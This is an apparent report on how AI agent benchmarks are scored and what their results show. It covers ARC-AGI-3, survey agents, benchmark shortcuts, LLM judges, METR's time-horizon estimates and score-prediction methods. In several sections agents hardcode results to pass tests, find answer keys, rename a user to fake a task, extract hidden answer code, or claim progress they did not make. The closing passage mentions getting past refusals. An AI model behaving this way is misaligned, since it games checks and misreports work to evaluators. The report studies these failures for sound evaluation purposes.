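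By early 2026, the static puzzles had become easy for the best models, and ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-3, the preview version of the same model scored 0.37%, the best result in the paper ARC Prize published at the March launch. An April revision put the best score at 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Skill at inferring rules from given examples evidently did not prepare these models to produce their own examples by acting.

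ARC Prize then examined 160 runs by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). According to The Decoder, both models made three kinds of error.

The most common failure was to notice what individual actions did without seeing how they fitted together. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that to copy a target picture, it had to line up the container before pouring.

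The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 guessed from what looked like bricks and a paddle that it might be playing Breakout, but the game was about key combinations. Supposed similarities to Tetris, Frogger or Pong misled the models in other runs. A wrong guess would do little harm if the agent tested it, but the models used their actions playing the wrong game.

The last error was learning the wrong lesson from success. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, working on the theory that a click would teleport its character. The game required it to match shapes and push them, but the first level was so simple that clicking happened to work. The success seemed to confirm the theory, so Opus applied it to the second level and got stuck clicking on targets. Retries can't fix this kind of error, because the feedback that the agent had completed the first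 level was correct.

The two models also handled their theories differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one early and keep it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes found the right one, but then didn't act on it. More exploration might have helped Opus, while GPT-5.5 needed to stop exploring. The Decoder gives examples of these errors but no counts. The examples are based partly on the models' stated reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their actions.

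Scores on the games soon rose from near zero. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. On the static ARC-AGI-1, Opus 5 scored 97.5%, and OpenAI reports 98.5% for Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 5 and Astra therefore differed by at most one point on the static puzzles but by up to about 62 points on the games. The static scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference that large.

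ARC Prize obtained Astra's 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. A second score from the same day, 99.9%, came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. In a long game, an agent that loses track of what it has already tried has to rediscover it, so better management of its history would plausibly help. But the two scores alone don't show which feature mattered.

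ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models, since the other score depends partly on software that one company built for its own model. Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's features, more than twice what Opus 5 had scored in July, and software that manages the context doesn't by itself work out the rules of a game. The headline of an article in The Next Web, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", is therefore too strong. To measure the model's share of the remaining 37 points, someone would have to run other models with equally good context management.

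The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do. The model was capable of playing nearly all the games that someone might have judged beyond it from the Standard result. But a company that uses Astra with a different harness can't count on 99.9%, because its agent may lack the features that raised the score.

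## Records of agent runs and what produced the success

A success rate counts every run that ended well, whether the agent worked out its answers, guessed them, found them on the page or took a shortcut. The run record often shows which happened, but not always. At the clinic, an agent that happens to guess Thursday first leaves almost the same record as one that worked it out. Testers can tell the two apart by repeating the run, since lucky guesses rarely recur. If they suspect a clue on the page gave the answer away, they can remove the clue and see whether the agent still succeeds.

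### A survey that accepts wrong answers

Panda and colleagues removed the clues from a survey that their agent had been completing with apparent ease. They had built the survey to resemble those that researchers use to collect data online. The first page had nine ordinary questions and an attention check, a question meant to catch respondents who aren't reading carefully. The second page had four questions asking the respondent to choose between two pictures, a picture-based attention check, and some distorted text to copy out. The last page had the submit button and a question asking whether the respondent was an AI.

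The agent ran on one of three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5-7B. Each model attempted the survey 200 times, half of them with an instruction to answer everything on a page before moving on. None of the models can process pictures, but the agent had a high submission rate with all three. In submitted runs, it always passed the attention checks on both pages and usually chose the right picture.

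The page itself contained the answers. Websites often describe their pictures in the underlying markup, partly for accessibility, and the harness passed these descriptions to the model, so it could answer questions about the pictures by reading text. Panda and colleagues replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels and left the rest of the survey unchanged. The agent still submitted the survey at a high rate, but its accuracy on the picture questions fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Of the six ways a model can fail a question yet complete the task, this is the one in which the environment displays the answer. These models could not have answered a standalone question that showed them only the pictures.

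The submission rate stayed high because it did not depend on correct answers. A run counted as complete once the agent reached the page after submission. The nine ordinary questions had no right answers, and Panda and colleagues kept the answer key for the others outside the survey, so the site could not detect or reject a wrong choice. The submission rate is good evidence that the agent can operate a long form, but it does not measure whether the agent filled it in correctly.

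A different problem with the accuracy figures is that they cover only the runs the agent submitted. Some of the other runs failed because the agent gave a wrong or invalid answer, and those failures don't lower its accuracy. Suppose an agent submits 80 of 100 runs and all 80 pass the checks, while 10 of the other 20 fail because of a bad answer to a check. Its reported accuracy is 100%, although it passed in at most 90% of its runs.

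Scoring only finished runs can also hide an ability. Panda and colleagues tested three models that can process pictures, and two of them, LLaVA 1.6 and MiniCPM-V 2.6, never finished the survey. Most of these models' failures were planning errors, such as choosing actions in the wrong order, so nobody knows how well those two would have answered the picture questions. The third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finished a moderate share of its runs. Without the descriptions, it lost much less accuracy than the text-only models did, as expected of a model that can see the pictures. The text-only models still had better completion results, even though they lacked the ability that the picture questions were meant to test.

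Real surveys often contain similar descriptions, so the text-only agents' success could well carry over to them, which is a worry for survey researchers. But the same runs are not evidence that these agents could recognise what is in a photograph.

### Credit for doing nothing

On some benchmarks, an agent can score well without doing anything. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven, the task could be impossible or solvable without the ability it was meant to test, and in seven, the scorer could mark the outcome incorrectly.

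Some requests in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent should refuse them. An agent that returned only empty responses also left the ticket unchanged, so it received credit. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The benchmark ranked an agent that did nothing above the GPT-4o agent, which was obviously more capable. The same flaw affects higher scores, since an agent that scores 50% may have earned as few as 12 points on tasks that required action. Anyone who read the do-nothing agent's run records would have seen the flaw immediately. SafeActBench avoids it by requiring agents to look up the evidence before they decline to act.

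Zhu and colleagues found other ways agents could get undeserved credit. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few inputs. Earlier researchers had found that KernelBench left the right answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, some wrong repairs passed the tests, so 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect.

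Faults can also lower scores. Some of WebArena's sites limited how often an agent could send requests, which made tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers write a program that solves each task, to prove it can be solved, and look closely at odd patterns in early results. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

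### What the records contain

Designers can't anticipate every shortcut, so someone has to read the records. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total. They used a language model to search 1,634 records from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged records by hand.

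On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, agents found the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. Some agents also scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On the other two benchmarks, which involve scientific programming and reproducing published results, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. The true number of shortcuts may be higher, because checking flagged records by hand can reveal false alarms but not shortcuts that were never flagged.

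More seriously, the official τ-bench software includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, some of them from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded that agent's results.

Agents sometimes create shortcuts that did not already exist in the test environment. In a well-known early example from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, an agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question but couldn't find that person on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A scorer that only checked whether the agent had messaged someone with the right name would have passed the run.

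On the two programming benchmarks, agents almost always had at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Across all three benchmarks, agents that fixed a failed call or a missed instruction partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. This is consistent with agents succeeding by adapting but doesn't establish it, because a stronger model or an easier task would make both the repair and the success more likely. Agents that checked their results with tools were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, but for the same reason, this doesn't establish that checking caused the success.

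Many of the failures were weak evidence that the agents couldn't do the tasks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent hit at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer, because the prompt told it not to guess and it wasn't sure it had enough. Someone who saw only the scores would assume it hadn't found the answer.

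Some failures would also do much more harm than others. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents use the wrong credit card to book a flight. Web benchmarks typically score such a run zero, the same as one in which the agent declines to act.

### When a language model reads the record

In many benchmarks, a language model judge reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how far an agent's stated reasoning can mislead such a judge. The experimenters had a model rewrite the reasoning in 800 records of web tasks and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one record, the agent clicked on 31 March when the user had asked for 30 March. The judge correctly failed the original record but passed the rewritten one, in which the agent claimed to have selected the right date.

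Two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, wrongly passed 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs when the reasoning included false claims of progress. Changes of tone alone, such as sounding more confident, added 5 to 10 points. Telling the judges not to trust the agent's account reduced the increase from invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 points to 3 for the reasoning model o4-mini.

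When the agent's reasoning was hidden, judges had trouble making sense of its actions and recognised fewer of the real successes, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. Judges may therefore seem more resistant to misleading reasoning partly because they are stricter overall.

The experimenters produced the misleading text deliberately, so these figures don't show how often ordinary agents mislead a judge. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier. Still, agents in BreakingWeb often declared unfinished tasks finished even though no one had rewritten their reasoning. It is safest to treat the reasoning in a run record as claims to check against the agent's actions and the final state of the site.

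### Three scores from the same runs

Testers who find a shortcut still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length in human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. By that definition, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

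The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and there were few such tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite are designed to take 16 hours or more.

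Each treatment makes a different assumption about what Sol would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded, and leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. The run records can show that the model cheated, but not whether it needed to. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would test this more directly, provided the model didn't find new ones.

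METR judged from other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task can influence how often the model cheats.

### Completion rates on realistic tasks

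Some newer benchmarks use everyday tasks and check more carefully what the agent did. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* has agents complete tasks such as ordering food on live websites, and captures the final request each agent sends. The scorer first checks whether the request has the right form and destination. A language model then judges its contents, so an agent that enters the wrong delivery address fails even if it submits the order through the right page.

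The difference between the two checks can be large. Owl Alpha, a model on the leaderboard, sent a request of the right kind in 63 of 130 runs, but only 24 of those requests had the right contents. If the test had only required submission, as the survey experiment did, the model would have scored 48% instead of 18%. Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports that the best model in the original results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33% of the tasks, while agents score 65% to 75% on traditional benchmarks. Live websites are probably harder than simulated ones, so stricter scoring may not explain the whole gap.

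In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) required agents to combine information from several live websites. One task was to choose a laptop by comparing specifications, stock and reviews across shops and watching video reviews. Tasks involved an average of seven complex actions, such as dragging a map, and four demanding visual steps, such as reading a chart. An agent succeeded only if it met every requirement of the task.

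Manus had the highest success rate of the eight agents, most of which were tested in late 2025. It succeeded 8.0% of the time, while twelve computer science graduate students, given an hour per task, succeeded 10.0% of the time. The standard deviations were 2.0 and 2.5 points, so the two-point gap is no reason to think that people were better at these tasks than Manus.

Xu and colleagues examined the failed human attempts and found that people usually failed because they left out a single requirement, not because they couldn't carry out a step. CAP's scorer also relies on the final answer and the web pages it cites, not a record of the actions, so someone who dragged the map correctly but didn't report the result would get no credit for it. This may partly explain why the students scored only 35% on the complex actions.

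The ranking changes when partial credit is counted. Comet, a commercial browser agent, earned 48% of the available credit on average, compared with 35% for the students and 23% for Manus, but it fully completed only 6% of the tasks. Manus fully completed 8%, although it passed only about a third of the checks on individual actions and visual steps. If each check had been an independent one-in-three chance, Manus would almost never have passed all eleven or so in the same task, so the tasks it completed must have been much easier for it than the average.

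ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests newer models on 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses, booking venues and replying to long email threads. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. These figures are provisional and come from press coverage, because the full paper had not yet been published.

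ShellBench counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion, and 51% of the failures came from leaving part of the job undone. In one task, agents had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party. They picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 of those attempts met all the requirements. Most of the others failed because the agent didn't include the files that supported the budget and timing. A test that asked only which restaurant to choose would have suggested near-perfect performance, which would have been accurate for a user who just wanted the name.

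The agents met all the correctness criteria in 26,151 runs, but failed a safety check in about one in ten of these. The safety checks include whether an agent recognises and withholds a confidential access token. According to Faisal, 15.7% of all runs failed at least one safety check.

The harness also mattered, though generally less than the choice of model. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full completed 56% of the tasks in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but worse in Claude Code. Astra has a general score of 80% on OpenAI's own benchmark of everyday tasks, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. That benchmark uses different tasks, with criteria written by ChatGPT users, so the higher score doesn't contradict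 ShellBench's.

ShellBench also ran each task three times under identical conditions. Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times (its pass^3) on 48.8%. If each run had independently had a 62.5% chance of success, Astra's average, these figures would have been about 95% and 24%. Astra's results on the same task were therefore much more consistent than if its runs had been independent. It failed all three runs on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on about another quarter. If the average covers the same runs, the tasks it failed all three times account for about two thirds of its failures, and retrying them would probably not have helped much.

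## Score comparisons across many models

Most of the evidence so far compares how one model at a time performs on questions and on tasks. But someone choosing between models usually has a table of test scores and wants to know whether the models near the top also make the best agents. Some researchers find only weak links between scores on narrow tests and agent benchmarks, while others predict agent scores to within a few points from 100 short questions.

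Studies that compare many models use correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to measure how scores on two tests are related. An ordinary correlation of 1 means the models' scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

### Weak links

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus (a set of short programming problems) with their scores on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All three correlations were weak. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their SWE-bench scores differed by as much as 30 points.

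Each model's narrow scores came from its base version, before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and act as an agent, while its SWE-bench score came from the version after that training. Developers may put very different amounts of effort into this training, so equally good base models can become agents of differing ability. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what can be inferred from a finished model's own narrow scores.

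In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten finished models on their General AgentBench, which covers search, programming, reasoning over long documents, and tool use, and gives the agent the tools for all of these at once. They compared the scores with those from three tests in which a model reads a very long text and answers in a single turn. They report weak correlations, except for a moderate one between one of the reading tests and the benchmark's reasoning tasks, which also consist mainly of extracting figures from long documents.

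Their statistic is unusual, however. For each pair of models, they correlated the size of the gap on the reading test with the size of the gap on the agent tasks, ignoring which model was ahead. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 70 on one test and 70, 60 and 40 on the other. The gaps are the same size on both tests, so this method gives a perfect correlation even though the ranking is reversed. It can also understate a real relationship. If scores follow a normal distribution, an ordinary correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.22 under this method.

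In the published tables, the models' average reading scores and average agent scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.46. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.84, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly negative relationship to a strong positive one. Leaving out just one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best reading average but ranked sixth as an agent, raises the correlation to 0.70.

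The harness also affects the correlation. When Li and colleagues gave agents only the tools needed for each task, the correlation was 0.69 with all ten models included. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on the long-document tasks in that setting and 24.0% with the full set of tools. The reading scores were the same in both comparisons, so the narrow tests may look weak partly because models differ in how well they handle irrelevant tools.

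In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) compared model rankings on their benchmark with rankings on three general tests. The rank correlations were 0.67 for MMMU-Pro (academic questions with images), 0.59 for GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 0.44 for ChartQAPro (questions about charts). They conclude that strong performance on general tests does not reliably predict competence as an agent.

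But these correlations are between narrow tests and AgentVQA, which is itself a narrow test. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on screenshots, videos and other material from web use, robotics, games and similar settings. The model picks a letter and never acts.

One draft question showed a phone screen and asked for the next action to delete a Lyft account. The intended answer was to open the Lyft app directly, but the option to open the list of apps would also have worked with one extra step. A multiple-choice test would mark that option wrong, even though an agent that chose it could still delete the account. Gupta and colleagues repaired or removed such questions, and only about 22% of their initial candidates passed all the checks.

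Scores on the test also depend heavily on the model's settings. GPT-5.6 Sol got 47.0% of the web questions right with extended reasoning and 16.0% without it. A table that lists a model under only one setting may give it a misleading rank.

### How the range of models affects a correlation

Correlations also depend on which models a study includes. Suppose every model's agent score is 20 points below its narrow score, plus or minus 10 points for everything the narrow test misses. Here are eight invented models with widely spread narrow scores:

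| Narrow score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent score | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 |

The correlation is 0.92. Now take four strong models that follow exactly the same rule:

| Narrow score | 85 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent score | 75 | 56 | 57 | 78 |

Among the strong models, the correlation between narrow test scores and agent scores is 0.11. It is low because these models differ by only three points on the narrow test, so other influences on their agent scores obscure the trend. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The narrow test is as informative as before, since subtracting 20 from a model's score still predicts its agent score to within 10 points.

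The six models had similar MMLU scores, and the newest models on ARC-AGI differed far more on the games than on the static puzzles. Among models like these, the narrow score is little help in identifying the better agent, though it could still distinguish all of them from a much weaker model.

Range restriction does not explain every weak result, since the reading averages in General AgentBench varied widely, from 31 to 69. Errors in scoring agent tasks, such as SWE-bench tests accepting wrong repairs, can also weaken a correlation.

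### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

The strongest positive result comes from Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. They wanted a cheap substitute for agent benchmarks, which can cost thousands of dollars per model. They started with more than 44,000 questions from 19 narrow tests and looked for 100 on which a model's answers would predict its average score on an agent benchmark. The method builds on earlier findings that a model's scores on different tests follow regular patterns. *Collaborative Performance Prediction* (2024), for example, used such patterns to fill in missing scores.

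For each agent benchmark, PACE works as follows.

1. Record how each model in the fitting set scored on every question, along with its average score on the agent benchmark.
2. Calculate each question's relevance, $|\rho_i|$, where $\rho_i$ is the rank correlation between the models' scores on question $i$ and their agent scores. The bars mean that the sign does not matter.
3. Find a small number of patterns that account for most of the differences between models across all the questions, using a technique called singular value decomposition. One pattern might be that some models do better on nearly everything. A question's leverage, $h_i = \sum_c V_{c,i}^2$, measures how much it contributes to these patterns, where $V_{c,i}$ is the weight of question $i$ in pattern $c$.
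4. Choose one group of questions by relevance alone and another by relevance times leverage, $h_i|\rho_i|$, for a total of 100.
5. For each group, fit a weighted sum of the scores, $\hat{y} = w^\top x$, that comes as close as possible to the known agent scores. Here $x$ holds a model's scores and $w$ the fitted weights. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two groups' predictions.

The agent scores are uncertain because each benchmark contains only a few hundred tasks, so Song and colleagues resampled the tasks many times and fitted the weights to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

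To test the method, they predicted the score of each of 14 models after choosing the questions and fitting the weights using only the other 13. The four agent benchmarks were GAIA and three sets of software tasks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images) and SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a bug).

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
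|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the weakest rank correlation. This can happen when models' scores are close together, because even a guess near the average then has a small error. Lasso, a standard method that chooses questions and weights in one step, had a rank correlation of only 0.15 on this benchmark, yet its average error was just 2.82 points. An error of two points is therefore weak evidence that a method predicts well, and rank correlation is more useful for choosing between similar models.

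### Which questions PACE selected

The selected questions were an odd mix. The table shows how many of the 100 came from three of the narrow tests, and the most that could have come from LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning about short passages. The LogiQA limits are calculated by subtraction, using the published counts for each skill.

| Agent benchmark | PlanBench (planning) | VisualPuzzles | VisualWebBench (reading web pages from images) | LogiQA, at most |
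|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 29 | 34 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| SWT-bench | 56 | 5 | 34 | 0 |

Logic questions that a model might fail on their own therefore played a small part at most. But LogiQA supplied only 2% to 3% of the pool, so a random choice of 100 questions would have included about two or three LogiQA questions. The counts therefore don't show that logic matters less to an agent than other skills. They are more informative about MMLU, which accounts for nearly half of the questions listed for the 19 tests but shared those same few places with LogiQA and other tests.

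Song and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that the selection reveals which skills each agent benchmark demands. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 63 of the 100 questions selected for it came from the two visual tests in the table, and only seven tested writing code. They explain that most of the 14 models already handle the coding questions, so those questions no longer separate the models. By the same reasoning, the selection could leave out a skill that is essential to every task if all the models have it.

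PACE can also select a question because better agents tend to get it wrong, since its relevance score ignores whether the association is positive or negative. When the fitted weight for such a question is negative, a wrong answer raises the model's predicted agent score. PACE can therefore predict well even when higher scores on a narrow test don't go with higher agent scores.

### The risk of fitting to 14 models

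With so many questions and so few models, some questions will correlate strongly with the agent scores by chance. Even if none of the 44,000 questions had any connection to an agent benchmark, roughly 45 would still have a correlation stronger than 0.8 with it, positive or negative, across 13 models. This estimate is rough because it treats the scores as continuous. A formula with 100 adjustable weights can also fit 13 agent scores perfectly without capturing anything useful.

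Lasso did much worse on held-out models than on the models used to fit it. Its average error rose from 0.51 to 5.69 points, and its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.88 to 3.80 points, and its correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.81. Scoring each question separately before fitting the weights seems to have helped, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

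The test was still fairly easy because 11 of the 14 models had at least one relative from the same developer in the set. For example, the prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 drew on data from Opus 4.5. Leaving out all of a developer's models would better show how well the method works on unfamiliar models. Song and colleagues also tuned some settings on held-out models, and if they used the same models to measure the error, the reported error is slightly too low.

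They warn that the error may be larger for models unlike the 14 they used, and recommend refitting as new models appear. They also warn that a developer who knows the 100 questions could train a model on them and raise its predicted score without making it a better agent. This is a realistic concern, because when Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained on single web skills, the completion rate on full tasks barely changed.

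### Why the results differ

PACE's 14 models were all fairly strong, so range restriction should have made prediction difficult. Choosing individual questions partly avoids this problem. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and every strong model gets the same 900 right and the same 50 wrong. Their total scores can differ by at most five percentage points, but the other 50 questions may separate them clearly. PACE looks for questions like those, while a comparison of whole benchmarks averages them with the 950 that don't distinguish the models. Song and colleagues didn't report how well whole benchmarks would have predicted the same 14 models' results, so it is unclear how much of PACE's success comes from selecting questions.

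Questions that closely resemble the task also seem to predict performance on it better. Qin and colleagues turned successful agent runs into questions. Some show the start of a run and ask which plan should come next, and others ask for the next command. Base models' scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with their finished versions' SWE-bench scores than their MMLU, EvalPlus or GSM8K scores did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it left out several models whose base versions weren't public. Some of the questions also came from SWE-bench Lite, which is closely related to the benchmark they were meant to predict.

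AgentVQA provides similar evidence. Across 12 models, scores on its spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on the physical track of SpatialWorld, a benchmark where agents act in simulated environments. Scores in AgentVQA's other areas had weaker correlations with that track. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that competence as an agent is a collection of separate abilities. But they did not compare the general tests, such as GPQA-Diamond, with SpatialWorld, so it is unknown whether those tests would have predicted SpatialWorld scores less well.

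Scores on unrelated tests would also be positively correlated if strong models tend to do better at most things. This could explain why visual questions predicted text-only bug fixing. It could also explain why PACE performed about as well with 25 questions as with 100. With 25, its average error was 4.02 points and its rank correlation was 0.83. If overall strength accounts for much of the prediction, the results provide little evidence about whether a particular task requires a particular skill.

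### From an average to one model and one task

Even a perfect prediction of a model's average score would not show which tasks the model can do. For example, two models might each complete six out of ten tasks, one completing tasks 1 to 6 and the other tasks 5 to 10. A method that predicts 60% for both would be exactly right, but someone who needs task 1 done couldn't use those predictions to choose between the models.

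A low predicted score doesn't mean a model will fail a particular task either. A model with a correctly predicted score of 30% on a benchmark of 500 tasks will complete 150 of them. A single wrong answer also barely changes the prediction, because the prediction combines 100 answers. In Slater and colleagues' belief experiment, which did match individual questions with tasks, GPT-5 completed most of the tasks whose matching questions it had failed.

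PACE is also limited because all its agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands. In General AgentBench, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.5 points when agents had only the relevant tools and by 2.1 points when they had all the tools. A formula fitted to one of these settings would predict the wrong gap for the other.

There is also little evidence about web tasks like the clinic booking. Three of PACE's four benchmarks test software work. The fourth, GAIA, involves web browsing, but its agents only have to find an answer, not change anything on a site. Song and colleagues list browser-based agents among the cases they have not yet studied. AgentVQA's web questions use recorded screens, and SWE-bench Verified, which APTBench is meant to predict, contains no web tasks.

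General AgentBench comes closest, because its search tasks include 65 from WebVoyager. The correlation between the models' average reading scores and their WebVoyager scores is 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.89. Even these tasks may not require an agent to operate a website. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, the agent had to find a language model on Hugging Face and did so by querying the site's catalogue directly through a tool.

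## What a failed narrow test supports in a capability assessment

Score comparisons can help someone choose between models, but a capability assessment usually concerns one model and one task. An assessor may need to know whether an agent can book the clinic's appointment, or whether it could help someone break into a company's network, and may have little more to go on than a failed narrow test. The rule-out inference from that failure needs four premises:

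1. The test measures a skill, S.
2. The model lacks S.
3. The task needs S.
4. Nothing in the environment can replace S.

In the clinic case, S is the ability to check a slot against three rules at once. The fourth premise was false because the site checked the slots itself.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true, so small doubts add up. An assessor who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 66% sure that all four are true. To be 95% sure of all four, they would need to be nearly 99% sure of each. Even if a premise is false, the agent might still fail for an unrelated reason, such as a pop-up it can't close.

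### What the questions measure

A single wrong answer doesn't identify a missing skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which uses test failures to decide what to train a model on, lists other possible causes: a random error, ambiguous wording, or a scoring program that misreads the answer. It defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions. An assessor would therefore need many booking questions that differ in controlled ways. If the model fails only when the answer depends on the length of a slot, it may be able to combine three rules but tend to overlook durations.

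Adding questions to a test doesn't correct a fault that all the questions share. Most of GLM-5.2's wrong answers in SafeActBench's balanced control were invalid outputs, so a thousand more questions in the same format would mostly have measured more precisely how often it broke the format.

### Competence and performance

Even good questions show only a model's performance. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how a system behaves when someone prompts it to use its knowledge, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Psychologists found, for example, that infants stare longer at objects that seem to float without support than at supported ones, as if surprised. The infants apparently know that unsupported objects fall, even though they drop their toys as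 if they didn't. They may drop them only because they have poor motor control.

A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Because this test removed an obvious obstacle, Nim's failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, though it comes from one animal. Firestone draws a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, so the restricted choice couldn't explain why people did so much better.

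An assessor still needs a way to detect competence behind a poor performance. Philosophers have long analysed the ability to do something as a conditional: if the person tried, they would succeed. The assessor can apply this to a model without assuming it has intentions by counting an answer as an attempt only when it depends on the right facts. Suppose the model answers Thursday, and the assessor then swaps the lengths of the Wednesday and Thursday slots. A model that is checking the rules should now answer Wednesday. If the assessor only reorders the list, the answer should stay the same. A model that has memorised "Thursday" fails the first check, and one that always picks the third slot fails the second. The assessor then looks for the prompt and settings under which the model's attempts succeed most reliably.

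A model can fail a test of dangerous abilities because it refuses to answer, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 36%, but it answered 90% of the questions it attempted correctly, and someone who got past the refusals might see a success rate closer to 90%. That rate could be lower if the model mostly refused the harder questions.

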